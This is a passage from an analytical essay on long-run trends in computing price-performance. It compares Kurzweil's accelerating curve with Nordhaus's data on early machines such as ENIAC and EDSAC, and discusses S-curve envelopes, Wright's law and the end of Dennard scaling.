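That seems right, so the reply doesn't answer the objection. If "several million" means three million, the two machines differ by a factor of about six million in MIPS per dollar, before adjusting for inflation. But two endpoints can't show whether growth between them was constant, accelerating or full of jumps.

However, Tuomi's evidence damages the 18-month rule more than the century-long curve. Transistor counts do not measure price-performance, and the best price on the market can keep falling while one company stalls for three and a half years. Hedonic price indexes also tend to show slower improvement than direct measures of computing performance. His best point against Kurzweil is about the choice of dates and measures, because a subjective choice of points makes the fitted curve subjective too.

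Muehlhauser and Rieber ran into this problem when they tried to check a later version of Kurzweil's chart, which runs to 2010. They couldn't find the sources for its data or tell whether he had adjusted for inflation. They extended Koh and Magee's series instead, and found that MIPS per dollar was still growing exponentially. Kurzweil's projection for processor clock speed did worse. His 2005 book used an industry forecast to extend the trend to 2016, but clock speeds had already stopped growing exponentially in 2004.

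### New dots on an old curve

Jurvetson has updated a version of Kurzweil's chart into the 2020s. The chart's points move from Intel's CPUs (central processing units, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers) to Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), and then to chips specialised for neural networks. The chart shows only the best price-performance at each date, so it omits more than a decade of Intel processors.

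A CPU works through a program a few instructions at a time, while a GPU applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. If a calculation splits into thousands of identical parts, as the arithmetic of neural networks does, the GPU is the better buy and belongs on the chart. Many programs don't split that way, so the CPU series is still the relevant one for them. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of computation on ordinary processors fell by only about 3 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. Switching from CPUs to GPUs keeps the combined line rising, but the line then measures how cheaply a chip does highly parallel arithmetic rather than how cheaply a computer runs programs in general.

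Kurzweil made a similar change in his own projection. He notes that his figures from 2000 onwards assume neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than a conventional processor's. Some of the projected growth would therefore come from changing what counts as a calculation.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, adds one point to Kurzweil's chart and concludes that the trend has continued essentially unabated. The point is a graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, which performs about 21.5 trillion operations per second and cost $270. The table checks this conclusion by comparing the AMD card, and a $1,600 Nvidia card mentioned in the post's comments, with Kurzweil's published formula, which gives about 10,700 trillion calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023.

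| Card and type of operation | Trillion operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, 32-bit | 80 | 135-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, general-purpose | 52 | 208-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 8-bit matrix arithmetic | 413 | 26-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 8-bit, skipping zeros | 826 | 13-fold |

The RX 7600 has the price-performance the formula predicted for 2016, so it is about seven years behind the prediction. It can still look close to the trend because the curve rises by 21 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2023, and the card falls short by only two.

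In the Nvidia rows, speed depends heavily on the type of operation. The slowest and fastest figures for one card at one price differ 16-fold, which is nearly four years of progress at the formula's pace. The post's table labels the general-purpose speeds of both cards as 8-bit, and a commenter objected that it was comparing different kinds of operation. The last two rows are probably the fairest test of Kurzweil, given his assumption about neural networks, and they still fall well short. Adjusting for inflation would narrow all the gaps somewhat, but including the price of the computer that the card plugs into would widen them.

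The post mainly argues that an ordinary exponential would make computation roughly ten times cheaper by 2030, while the accelerating curve would make it closer to a thousand times cheaper. The thousandfold figure doesn't follow from the curve. The post puts the doubling time in 2023 at 0.93 years. If that stays constant, the gain over seven years is about 180-fold. If it keeps shrinking, as in Kurzweil's formula, the gain is about 260-fold. When a commenter asked about the thousandfold figure, the author explained that the fit was by eye and the number approximate, and guessed that the gain would be at least a hundredfold.

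Another commenter, a former chip designer, thought that growth was slowing. Using a public list of low-cost computing systems, the commenter found that a hundredfold gain in performance per dollar took six years, from 1997 to 2003, the next took nine years, and the most recent took eleven. The doubling time therefore lengthened from about 11 months to 20, whereas under a double exponential it would shrink. This finding rests on only four data points, but the 20-month figure is similar to Epoch AI's estimate for recent AI chips, a doubling every 1.7 years.

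One of the post's two answers to this kind of evidence is that prices can fall even if chips stop getting faster, because manufacturers can become more efficient. Commenters disagreed about how far prices could fall. One cited reports of 80 to 90 percent profit margins on Nvidia's most expensive chips, which would leave plenty of room for price cuts. The former chip designer replied that AMD, which makes the card on the chart, earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023.

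The other answer is that recent measurements cover only the GPU era, which may be flattening as earlier paradigms did. A new paradigm could then bring the trend back to the curve. This can't be ruled out, but the return would not be smooth. To get from the RX 7600 to the formula's value for 2030, price-performance would have to rise about 35,000-fold in seven years, doubling every five or six months. Starting from the most favorable figure in the table, it would still have to rise about 3,400-fold.

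## Whether electronic machines broke the trend in the 1940s

According to Kurzweil's formula, price-performance was already growing by about 17 percent a year in 1900, so the first electronic computers only continued an acceleration that was well under way. In Nordhaus's data, however, the cost of computation barely changed before the Second World War and then fell very fast from about 1945.

Nordhaus's main evidence is a spline regression on 235 observations, which fits a line to the logarithm of real cost. He let the line bend every ten years from 1945 to 1995, but not jump. The table compares his estimates with the growth rates that Kurzweil's formula gives for the middle of each period, all as logarithmic rates.

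| Period | Fall in cost, Nordhaus (% a year) | Growth in price-performance, Kurzweil's formula (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 22 (in 1920) |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 31 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 35 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 40 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 45 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 51 |
| After 1995 | 60.8 | 57 (in 2000) |

The pre-war rate of 0.6 percent has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so it can't be distinguished from zero. The change at 1945 is 44.5 points, with a standard error of 6.5, and is far too large to be due to chance. The only other statistically clear change is at 1985.

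Nordhaus also searched for the date of the first break with a Chow test, which checks whether one set of coefficients fits the data on both sides of a given year. The most likely year was 1944, though it was not clearly more likely than the years around it. In his 2002 version, he had placed the break at 1940 and found that costs rose by about 1.5 percent a year before then, a rate again not distinguishable from zero.

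The break also appears in raw addition speeds, so a change in how Nordhaus measures performance can't explain it. Around 1944 he stops rating machines by addition time alone and starts using broader measures, and a bad link between the two could have distorted the trend at that point. In the 2002 appendix, though, an electromechanical tabulator from 1907 does 3 additions a second, the Harvard Mark I (a relay computer from 1944) does 3.3, and ENIAC does 5,000.

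### Speed rose before cost fell

Speed and cost did not improve together. The table gives Nordhaus's medians for the machines of each period.

| Period | Speed (clerk = 1) | Cost per million computations (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1939 | 17.8 | 91.60 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 25.70 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | 0.76 (corrected) |
| 1960–1969 | 2,920,000 | 0.034 |

Between the first two periods, median speed rose 94-fold while median cost fell only 3.6-fold. Cost fell much more a decade later, by about 34-fold, while speed rose another 71-fold.

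The article prints the cost for the 1950s as 7.64E+01, or $76.40, but the sign of the exponent is almost certainly a misprint, and the corrected figure is about 76 cents. The printed figure would mean that the price of computation tripled after the 1940s. Nordhaus's growth rates for the intervals before and after the 1950s both imply about 76 cents, and his separate series for cost in hours of labour falls 45-fold between the 1940s and the 1950s.

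From the late nineteenth century to the 1900–1939 period, median speed grew 2.4 percent a year and median cost fell 1.1 percent a year. At those rates, the 94-fold gain in speed in the 1940s would have taken about 190 years, and the 3.6-fold fall in cost about 115. Nordhaus's growth rates imply that the typical machines of 1900–1939 and the 1940s were about 24 years apart, which would put speed about 165 years ahead of its trend and cost about 90 years ahead. By AI Impacts' thresholds, the change in speed is a large discontinuity and the change in cost an ordinary one.

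These figures are less dramatic than they sound, because dividing by the growth rate of a nearly flat trend turns even a modest gain into a century of progress. Small changes in the rate also change the result greatly. The 3.6-fold fall in cost is worth about 210 years of progress at the regression's rate of 0.6 percent a year, but 49 years at 2.6 percent, which is two standard errors faster. If costs were flat or rising before the war, the prewar trend would never have produced the fall.

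Another dataset gives a different answer. AI Impacts reads Muehlhauser and Rieber's series as showing a tenfold gain in price-performance roughly every 20 years before the 1940s. At that pace, a 3.6-fold gain would take 11 years, less than half the time that had actually passed, so the same fall in cost was slower than the trend. The comparison is rough because the series follows record-setting machines rather than medians, but it shows that the answer depends heavily on the estimate of the pre-war trend.

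The medians are sensitive to which machines are included. Nordhaus's 2007 median speed for the 1940s is 1,670 times that of a clerk, but none of the fourteen machines from that decade in his 2002 appendix ran near that speed. Eight were less than 400 times as fast as a clerk, and the other six were more than 6,000 times as fast. Adding two or three slow or fast machines could therefore move the median a long way.

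### From relays to stored programs

Figures for individual machines make this clearer. They come from the 2002 appendix, rescaled so that a clerk with pen and paper has a speed of 1 and a cost per computation of 1,000.

| Machine | Year | Switches | Speed | Cost per computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Tabulator | 1907 | Electromechanical | 54 | 54 |
| Zuse Z3 | 1941 | Relays | 69 | 83 |
| Atanasoff-Berry Computer | 1942 | Vacuum tubes | 304 | 20 |
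| Colossus | 1943 | Vacuum tubes | 6,100 | 7.2 |
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Relays | 89 | 930 |
| ENIAC | 1946 | Vacuum tubes | 40,000 | 4.0 |
| Bell Labs Model V | 1947 | Relays | 124 | 1,160 |
| IBM 604 | 1948 | Vacuum tubes | 25,000 | 0.90 |
| EDSAC | 1949 | Vacuum tubes | 42,000 | 0.73 |
| UNIVAC I | 1951 | Vacuum tubes | 143,000 | 1.5 |

The Harvard Mark I and the Model V, both relay machines, were far more expensive per computation than a tabulator of 1907. The Mark I cost $200,000 and did arithmetic at about the same cost as a clerk, while the Model V cost rather more per calculation. Their advantage was that they could carry out a long sequence of steps unattended, which the index does not measure.

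ENIAC's computations were only about 14 times cheaper than those of the 1907 tabulator, which is the fairer comparison for price-performance because it was the cheapest pre-war machine per computation. The improvement over the Mark I, which came only two years before ENIAC, was much larger. ENIAC was about 450 times as fast as the Mark I and 230 times cheaper per computation.

Counting only the cost of the machine, ENIAC's advantage was smaller still. A Victor adding machine of 1919 cost $100 and was less than five times as fast as a clerk, yet its purchase price per computation was less than twice ENIAC's. Nearly all the cost of computing with the Victor was its operator's wages, while the wages of ENIAC's small staff were spread over thousands of operations a second. So the main saving in 1946 was in labour. The machinery became cheap soon afterwards. The IBM 604, a commercial calculator,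 did nearly two-thirds as much work as ENIAC for about a sixteenth of the price.

EDSAC, built at Cambridge, was one of the first stored-program computers. It kept its instructions in the same kind of memory as its data, so users could change its task without rewiring it, and its next step could depend on an earlier result. EDSAC and ENIAC have almost the same speed on the index. This probably understates the progress from ENIAC to EDSAC, because the index measures arithmetic and not the range of problems a machine can handle.

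UNIVAC I, an early commercial computer, was over three times as fast as EDSAC but cost about twice as much per computation. EDSAC's lead is doubtful because its price is uncertain. The notes to the appendix give estimates from £2,500 to $1 million, and Nordhaus used Moravec's figure of $100,000 for lack of a better one. At $1 million, EDSAC would have cost more per computation than ENIAC. But UNIVAC's price excludes its peripherals, and including them would widen EDSAC's lead.

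Other prices are uncertain too. The Z3's price excludes labour, because Konrad Zuse built it himself. Estimates for the Harvard Mark I go as high as $500,000. The Model V's price comes from Moravec and is marked "highly suspect" in the notes. Errors of this size could change the order of the tube machines, but they couldn't close the gap of more than fortyfold between each of them and the two large relay computers in the table.

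### A step or a bend

Record prices suggest a faster rate of decline more than a one-time drop. The best cost per computation fell from 54 in 1907 to 20 in 1942, then to 7.2, 4.0, 0.90 and 0.73 by 1949. No machine beat the previous record by more than a factor of about 4.4. From 1942 to 1949 the best cost fell by 47 percent a year, almost exactly the rate Nordhaus estimates for the decade after 1945.

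Whether electronic machines broke the trend depends on how two unusual machines are treated. The Atanasoff-Berry Computer needed its operator to enter each computation by hand, and Colossus was a British codebreaking machine whose speed at ordinary arithmetic is hard to define. Without them, the record low price for a given level of performance falls 14-fold in one step, from the 1907 tabulator to ENIAC.

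Later machines give another way to estimate the jump in price-performance. Between the IBM 604 of 1948 and the IBM 360/44 of 1966, the lowest cost of computing fell by about 40 percent a year. Extended backwards, that trend line reaches the cost of the 1907 tabulator in about 1938. If the decline sped up then, that alone explains the data, without a jump. If the trend didn't change until 1944, the line was by then 12 times below the tabulator's cost, so price-performance must have jumped by that factor. There are too few reliable data from 1938 to 1944 to tell which happened.

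Even the twelvefold jump would equal only about six years of progress at the post-war rate. It looks like centuries of progress only because earlier improvement was so slow. The evidence that the rate of improvement rose is therefore strong, but the evidence for a jump in price-performance is weak and is consistent with a moderate one at most.

A jump in speed is much more plausible. ENIAC was about 450 times as fast as the Mark I, which came only two years earlier. Even at the 47 percent a year by which median speed grew from the 1940s to the 1950s, that gain was worth 13 years of progress. If Colossus is counted, the gain is spread over several machines, but they all appeared within about five years. The machines of 1941 were hardly faster than the tabulator of 1907.

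War funding may explain why speed came first. The US Army appropriated $486,804 for ENIAC. Nordhaus counts the whole sum as part of the machine's cost, so the subsidy doesn't make its computations look artificially cheap. But an army that needs results quickly will pay for speed that a business could do without, and military money probably got some machines built sooner. If so, the war made the transition sharper than the technology alone would have.

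Wartime funding is a less convincing explanation of the new slope, because it can't have kept costs falling for the next six decades, and by 1948 a commercial product, the 604, was already cheaper per computation than ENIAC. Public money still paid for some post-war computers, such as those at the army's own laboratories, so the appendix doesn't show how fast a purely commercial industry would have reduced costs.

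### One accelerating curve or two slopes

Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree about how much price-performance improved before 1940, as well as about the shape of the curve. Kurzweil's formula implies that it grew about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, while Nordhaus's pre-war rate implies about 1.3-fold growth. The pace that AI Impacts reads from Muehlhauser and Rieber's series implies 100-fold growth over the same period.

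Kurzweil plots speed against the price of the machine, whereas Nordhaus adds the wages of its operator, but this difference explains little of the gap. In Nordhaus's appendix, the purchase cost per computation fell only fivefold between the Odhner calculator of 1874 and the Victor of 1919, and no machine improved on the Victor until Colossus.

The choice of early machines probably matters more. Costs per computation for the pre-1940 machines in the appendix differ by a factor of nearly 200. The five most expensive all date from 1911 to 1929, and Nordhaus took their ratings from Moravec without recalculating them. Expensive machines late in the period make the pre-war trend look flatter, or even make costs seem to rise. The standard error of Nordhaus's pre-war slope measures only the scatter of the points, not errors in the data, so his near-zero rate is less certain than the regression makes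 it look.

The post-war data are better, and they don't fit a steadily accelerating curve well. Over four decades, Nordhaus's estimated rate of improvement falls from 45 percent a year to 22 percent, while the rate given by Kurzweil's formula rises from 31 percent to 45 percent. Most of the individual slowdowns are statistically weak, but the acceleration that the formula requires doesn't appear until 1985.

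Nagy and colleagues found that a curve with one break and a gradually accelerating curve fitted their series about equally well, so a breakpoint that fits the data need not mark a technological revolution. The same caution applies to Nordhaus's Chow test, because it compares a break with no break rather than with gradual acceleration.

Even if all of these doubts are justified, the growth rate rose substantially. Even with the faster pre-war growth in Muehlhauser and Rieber's series, the time needed for a tenfold gain fell from about 20 years to five. How abruptly it fell is much less certain. The fall could have taken a year or two around 1944, as Nordhaus's estimates suggest, or most of two decades.

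### The second acceleration

The change in 1985 was larger than the one in 1945, though less well known. The annual rate of cost decline increased by 53 percentage points, from 22 percent to 74 percent.

The exact date of the acceleration, 1985, means little because it is one of the ten-year marks at which Nordhaus's regression could change slope. He did search for the best year for the wartime break. In the 2002 version, he put the marks at the start of each decade, and the acceleration appeared at 1980. That version also dates the slow period to 1960–1980 rather than 1975–1985. He could not establish exactly when the slowdown happened or why.

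Another analysis gives some support for a period of slower growth. AI Impacts reports that Sandberg and Bostrom found that growth in MIPS per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s before speeding up again, though their data partly overlap with Nordhaus's.

Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median machine in Nordhaus's data only doubled in speed and lost half its memory, but its computations became about 12 times cheaper. The arrival of personal computers had filled the sample with small, inexpensive machines, which held down the median speed and memory even though buyers were still getting faster computers.

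The choice of test also complicates this acceleration, as it did the one in 1944, because Nordhaus's Dhrystone ratings begin in 1984. But growth in median clock speed, which doesn't depend on any benchmark, also accelerated, from 4 percent a year between the 1970s and the 1980s to 30 percent a year between the 1980s and the 1990s. So the second acceleration is probably real, even if a new test and a new mix of machines exaggerate it.

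The first break came at about the time the vacuum tube replaced the relay, but no new kind of switch caused the one around 1985, when the microprocessor was already 14 years old. Nordhaus notes that the industry made its gains of the following decades by improving the same basic design, which combined the stored-program architecture of the 1940s with descendants of Intel's first microprocessor.

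## How overlapping S-curves can make a smooth record

Every kind of switch used in computers has had limits. Kurzweil explains the long rise in price-performance as a chain of S-curves. On this view, a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limit, and by then another technology is ready to take over. The best price-performance on the market can therefore keep rising even though no single technology improves indefinitely.

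### A technology with a ceiling

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic equation. If P is a technology's price-performance and L is its ceiling, then

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/L)

While P is far below L, the bracket is close to 1, and P grows exponentially at the rate r. As P approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The solution is

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which the technology reaches half its ceiling.

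A technology might start at 1 unit per dollar, have a ceiling of 1,000, and at first improve tenfold every four years, so that r is 0.58. It would reach 9.9 units after four years, 91 after eight, 500 after twelve and 909 after sixteen. These points form an S on an ordinary chart, but on a logarithmic chart they form a nearly straight line that then flattens. The slow start disappears on the logarithmic chart because percentage growth is fastest at the beginning.

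Some technologies also improve slowly in percentage terms at first, because engineers are still solving basic problems. Their curves need a different formula, but writers call both shapes "S-curves". Writers also use the term for the number of people who own a product, which can level off while the product itself is still improving.

### Entering above or below the record

Buyers can choose any technology on sale, so the record follows the envelope, which is the best performance available at each date from any technology:

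E(t) = max[P₁(t), P₂(t), P₃(t), …]

If every technology improves gradually once it is on sale, the record can jump only when a new technology enters the market with better price-performance than any existing one. The size of the jump is the new technology's price-performance divided by the old record.

A new technology that starts below the record doesn't affect it until it catches up. The old and new technologies are then equal, so the record doesn't jump, but its slope always increases because the new technology must be improving faster than the old one to overtake it.

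In the invented example below, the incumbent is stuck at 1,000 units per dollar, and either successor improves tenfold every four years.

| Year | Incumbent | Successor entering at 100 | Record with that successor | Record if the successor enters at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 0 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 320 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
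| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The successor that enters at 100 takes over after four years, and the record changes slope without jumping. The one that enters at 10,000 raises the record tenfold in a day. Both improve at the same rate, so only the starting point determines whether buyers see a jump.

An incumbent that is still improving delays the takeover. With logarithmic growth rates, the delay is

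years to overtake = ln(record / entry level) / (successor's rate − incumbent's rate).

If the incumbent in the example were doubling every two years instead of standing still, the successor that enters at 100 would need about ten years to catch up. By then the record would be above 30,000, and the takeover would be even harder to see on a chart because the two slopes would differ less.

### Overlaps and gaps

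A record without jumps can still be far from smooth, because it goes flat if a successor is late. The next table pairs the earlier technology, which has a ceiling of 1,000, with a successor that has a ceiling of a million. The successor enters at 100 and also improves tenfold every four years at first.

| Year | First technology | Record if the successor enters in year 12 | Record if the successor enters in year 28 |
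|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 12 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 16 | 909 | 999 | 909 |
| 20 | 990 | 9,900 | 990 |
| 24 | 999 | 91,000 | 999 |
| 28 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 1,000 | 909,000 | 1,000 |
| 36 | 1,000 | 990,000 | 9,900 |

With the late successor, the record rises only 10 percent between years 16 and 32, even though only the successor's entry date has changed. To avoid a plateau, someone has to start selling the successor while the incumbent still has room to improve, and a successor that starts lower has to enter earlier.

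Even with the early successor, the record is uneven. It grows almost tenfold in the first four years but only doubles between years 12 and 16. This unevenness would be hard to see in real data, because up to year 32 the record is never much more than a factor of three from a straight line that rises a thousandfold every 16 years. That deviation is within the typical error around Nordhaus's trend.

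The slope of that line depends on how far apart the ceilings are and how often a successor takes over. Here each ceiling is a thousand times higher than the last and the takeovers are 16 years apart, which gives a tenfold gain every 5.3 years, close to the actual pace since the 1940s. A straight line requires this combination to persist, and Kurzweil's double exponential requires the ceilings to move further apart or the takeovers to come faster. A chain of limited technologies could produce steady growth, but the logistic equation gives no reason to expect either pattern.

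### Why successors usually start behind

New technologies tend to be expensive for their performance because their makers throw away many defective units, spread the cost of a factory over few sales, and have not yet found cheaper ways to make the product. A new technology can still find buyers if it does something the incumbent can't. In the theory of disruptive innovation, popularized by the business scholar Clayton Christensen, a product that is worse on the main measure survives in a niche that values some other quality. Sales there pay for improvements until the product is good enough for the mass market.

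*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) calls this a "lower attack" and calls entry above the incumbent an "upper attack". Flat liquid-crystal displays, for example, were more compact than older monitors while competing with them on resolution. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) describes how inkjet printers entered with the lowest performance in their market and became the dominant technology through small, frequent improvements.

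Competition also leads companies to start selling new technologies at a lower level of performance. A company that can already sell to a niche has little reason to wait until its product beats everything else. A large jump is more likely if a technology matures outside the market, or if a customer with unusual needs pays for it to skip the niche stage, as the US Army did with ENIAC.

Sood and Tellis's data don't show that new technologies usually start out performing worse than the incumbent. In their study of 36 technologies in seven markets, only 8 percent of the takeovers in performance came from technologies that started out worse and were introduced by firms new to the market. But this figure excludes technologies that started out worse and came from established firms, so it doesn't show how many of the successful technologies started behind.

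They also found that technologies that entered below the incumbent in performance were not cheaper, contrary to Christensen's theory, so they offered less performance per dollar. A product that outperforms the incumbent can also have worse price-performance if it costs enough more. The Harvard Mark I, for example, was faster than the 1907 tabulator but offered less performance per dollar. New technologies therefore probably enter below the record more often in price-performance than in raw speed.

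### Why one invention rarely moves the whole system

Buyers pay for complete computers, and this dilutes sudden progress in any one part. If a part accounts for a share *s* of the cost and becomes *k* times cheaper, the cost of the system is multiplied by

1 − s(1 − 1/k).

The processor made up 27 percent of the price of Dell's 2005 computer, so a tenfold fall in its price would have made the computer only 24 percent cheaper. Similarly, if a program spends half its time waiting for memory, even an infinitely fast processor can only double the program's speed.

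Progress in computing also depends on advances in chips, in the systems around them, and in adoption by buyers. Each level tends to break large advances into smaller ones.

A chip consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts. Engineers can double the number that fit in a given area by shrinking each part by only about 30 percent in length and width, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about a half. They can then repeat this step in the next generation. A car engine has few identical parts, so its designers have no comparable step to repeat.

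In a complete system, a faster chip is soon limited by memory, connections to other chips, or cooling. Engineers remove these bottlenecks one at a time, so users get the benefit of a better chip gradually. Software can also limit the benefit, because a chip that does many things at once is of little use to a program that has to do them in order.

At the adoption level, sales have to pay for the next generation of factories. Nagy and colleagues cite Jurvetson's estimate that the cost of a chip plant doubles every three years. Manufacturers can keep affording new plants only if the market also grows quickly, but customers take time to replace machines and find new uses for them. Even a chip maker that could skip three generations would need enough customers to pay for the plant.

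This dilution smooths out jumps much better than stalls. If one part accounts for 10 percent of a computer's cost, even making it free would lower the total by only 10 percent. But if that part stops getting cheaper while the price of everything else halves every two years, then after eight years it accounts for 64 percent of the cost, and the computer is two and a half times as expensive as it would have been if the part had kept pace.

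In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues offer a mathematical model based on a related idea. An innovation has many requirements, and it arrives only when engineers have met the last of them. If there are enough requirements and they are sufficiently independent, the probability F(t) that the innovation has arrived by date t usually takes one of three standard forms, whatever the details. Nagy and colleagues then assume that cost falls as this probability rises, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. Only a logarithm fits these assumptions, so

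performance = −1 / ln F(t).

One of the three forms gives exponential growth, one faster growth and one slower growth. The model could explain why technologies as different as punch cards and optical disks fall on the same family of curves. It is less helpful for explaining smoothness, because smoothness is partly an assumption of the model. Performance in the model depends on the probability that innovations arrive, which rises gradually, rather than on the dates when they actually arrive.

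### Targets, effort and experience

Besides overlapping technologies, planning around Moore's law may also have made the chip industry's record smoother. AIwire (2013) reports that the industry used the law to guide long-term planning, set research targets and plan capital investment. Sood and colleagues cite Moore's 2003 view that the law drove companies to invest heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors.

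A shared schedule, or roadmap, could keep progress closer to the trend. A company that falls behind has a reason to spend more, while one that gets ahead may gain little because its suppliers have planned their equipment, and its customers their products, around the expected date.

But the schedule can't explain the whole record, because costs were falling quickly well before Moore published a forecast. The target also sometimes changed to match the technology, as when Moore lowered his forecast in 1975.

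Research effort is a stronger candidate, at least for the period since 1970. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two factors:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that doubling the density of chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because companies kept hiring more researchers. If research productivity had fallen by the same factor while the number of researchers stayed constant, a doubling that used to take two years would have taken 36. That figure is probably too pessimistic, since fewer researchers would have duplicated less work and tried the most promising ideas first.

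A technology with diminishing returns to effort can still grow at a constant rate if effort grows fast enough. Silicon chips may have been moving up the flatter part of an S-curve for decades while rising effort kept their growth steady. So a smooth record doesn't show that a technology is far from its limits, and the record could bend if research spending stopped growing.

Another candidate is experience. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production rises by a given percentage:

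cost = a × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the total number of units ever made, a is a constant, and b measures how quickly producers learn. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Q lowers the cost by 20 percent. When Q grows exponentially, so that Q = Q₀e^(gt), the formula becomes

cost = aQ₀^(−b) × e^(−bgt)

and the cost falls exponentially over time. Under those conditions, Wright's law predicts the same straight line as a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year.

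Nagy, Jessika Trancik and two colleagues compared several such formulas on data from 62 industrial sectors, ranging from beer and aluminium to computers and solar cells. MIT News reports that Wright's law performed best, with Moore's law close behind, and quotes an outside engineer who thinks both fit the past equally well. The two laws should fit similarly if production grew roughly exponentially in most of the sectors. Their similar fit also makes it hard to tell from the comparison what caused costs to fall. Experience may have made products cheaper, but cheaper products also sell better, which raises production.

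If Wright's law is causal, it would smooth prices within a mature technology, because cumulative production built up over decades can't double in a few weeks. It would also explain why successor technologies start behind and then catch up. A technology that has produced a million units needs another million for its next 20 percent fall in cost, while one that has produced a thousand needs only another thousand. But costs can fall abruptly early on. Going from a thousand cumulative units to a million takes ten doublings, which at 20 percent each would make the product about nine times cheaper. If a manufacturer did that in a year, and the product was already close to the record, the change would look much like a jump to buyers.

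These causes are compatible with S-curves, and several probably operated together. They differ in what would end the smooth record. If the record depended on successive technologies, a late successor could end it. If it depended on research effort or production experience, it could end when research budgets or the market, respectively, stopped growing.

### S-curves drawn afterwards

An S-curve is very hard to recognize until the technology has stalled. The technology that started at 1 with a ceiling of 1,000 stood at 91 after eight years. With a ceiling of a million, it would have stood at 100. No historical price series is accurate enough to distinguish the two, yet four years later the technology would be at 500 with the lower ceiling and 999 with the higher one. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to early data is therefore mostly guessing the ceiling.

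The number of S-curves also depends on what counts as a technology. Sood and Tellis define one as a platform based on a unique scientific principle, and treat new components and layouts as improvements to the same technology. By that definition, separate transistors and integrated circuits are arguably one technology, although Kurzweil counts them as two paradigms. An analyst who can redraw the boundaries freely can explain any acceleration as a new curve and any slowdown as the end of an old one. Nordhaus found an acceleration around 1985 without a new kind of switch, so a bend in the record need not match a change of technology.

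Most of the theory failed when Sood and Tellis tested it on 14 technologies from four markets in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005). Performance stayed flat for long periods and then improved sharply, rather than following a single S-curve. The paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once, and sometimes not at all. Their 2010 study found the same pattern in a larger sample. Gas-discharge lamps, for example, stagnated for many years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, then regained it with a large improvement after almost 20 years.

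Sood and colleagues used this pattern to build Step And Wait, a model that predicts how long a technology will stay at its current level and how large its next improvement will be. They fitted it to 25 technologies and compared its forecasts for the final five years of data with those of other models.

| Model | Median error, from past performance alone | Median error, with added information |
|---|---|---|
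| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, and the added information includes the number of competing technologies and the year each one was introduced. In the first column, predicting no improvement for five years beat both smooth curves. Step And Wait's advantage is less clear when measured by percentage error, where it tied with the logistic and exponential models once all of them had the added information.

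Some stepping is inevitable in these data because they track the best product on sale each year, which changes only when a company releases a better one. The size of the steps is therefore more informative than their existence. For magnetic storage, the model's average step is an improvement of about 42 percent every 15 months. Steps of that size would be hard to see on a logarithmic chart of the whole history.

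These findings count against the S-curve more than against the envelope. Even if technologies cross several times, the record they form is continuous at every crossing, whatever the shape of their paths. But the condition for a jump has to be broader, because a technology can also leap past the record years after it enters the market, as a stagnant one may do when it finally improves. The studies also measured performance but not price, so they can't show how large the steps in price-performance were.

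### Whether a successor arrives in time

According to Sood and colleagues, an old technology might slow down because it reaches limits of size or complexity, or because companies move their investment to an alternative. If investment moves first, a successor already looks promising, so some overlap is likely. If a physical limit comes first, the slowdown gives companies a stronger reason to look for a successor, but they may not find one for decades.

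Kurzweil's five paradigms provide only four transitions from which to judge how often a successor arrives in time. These transitions are also a selected sample, since computing attracts this kind of study because its record kept rising.

Lighting shows that a series of successors isn't enough for fast improvement. The 25 technologies include five kinds of lamp, introduced between 1879 and 1989, and by the researchers' estimates none of them improved by more than about 15 percent a year. A lamp can't turn more than all of its electricity into light, so each new kind had less room to improve on the last. Computing grew much faster because each new switch had a far higher limit than the one it replaced. A successor to today's silicon transistors would also need a far higher limit, as well as an early enough start.

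## Transistor scaling and the stall in single-thread speed

For about thirty years, silicon chips improved largely because engineers kept making transistors smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why smaller transistors could also be faster and use less power. That relationship stopped holding in practice around 2004. Chips kept gaining transistors, but single-thread performance (the speed at which one processor core runs one sequence of instructions) has grown much more slowly since.

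### Dennard's rules

A transistor in a processor is a switch, and every time it changes state it has to move a small electric charge. Leaving out constant factors, the power this takes is

power = C × V² × f

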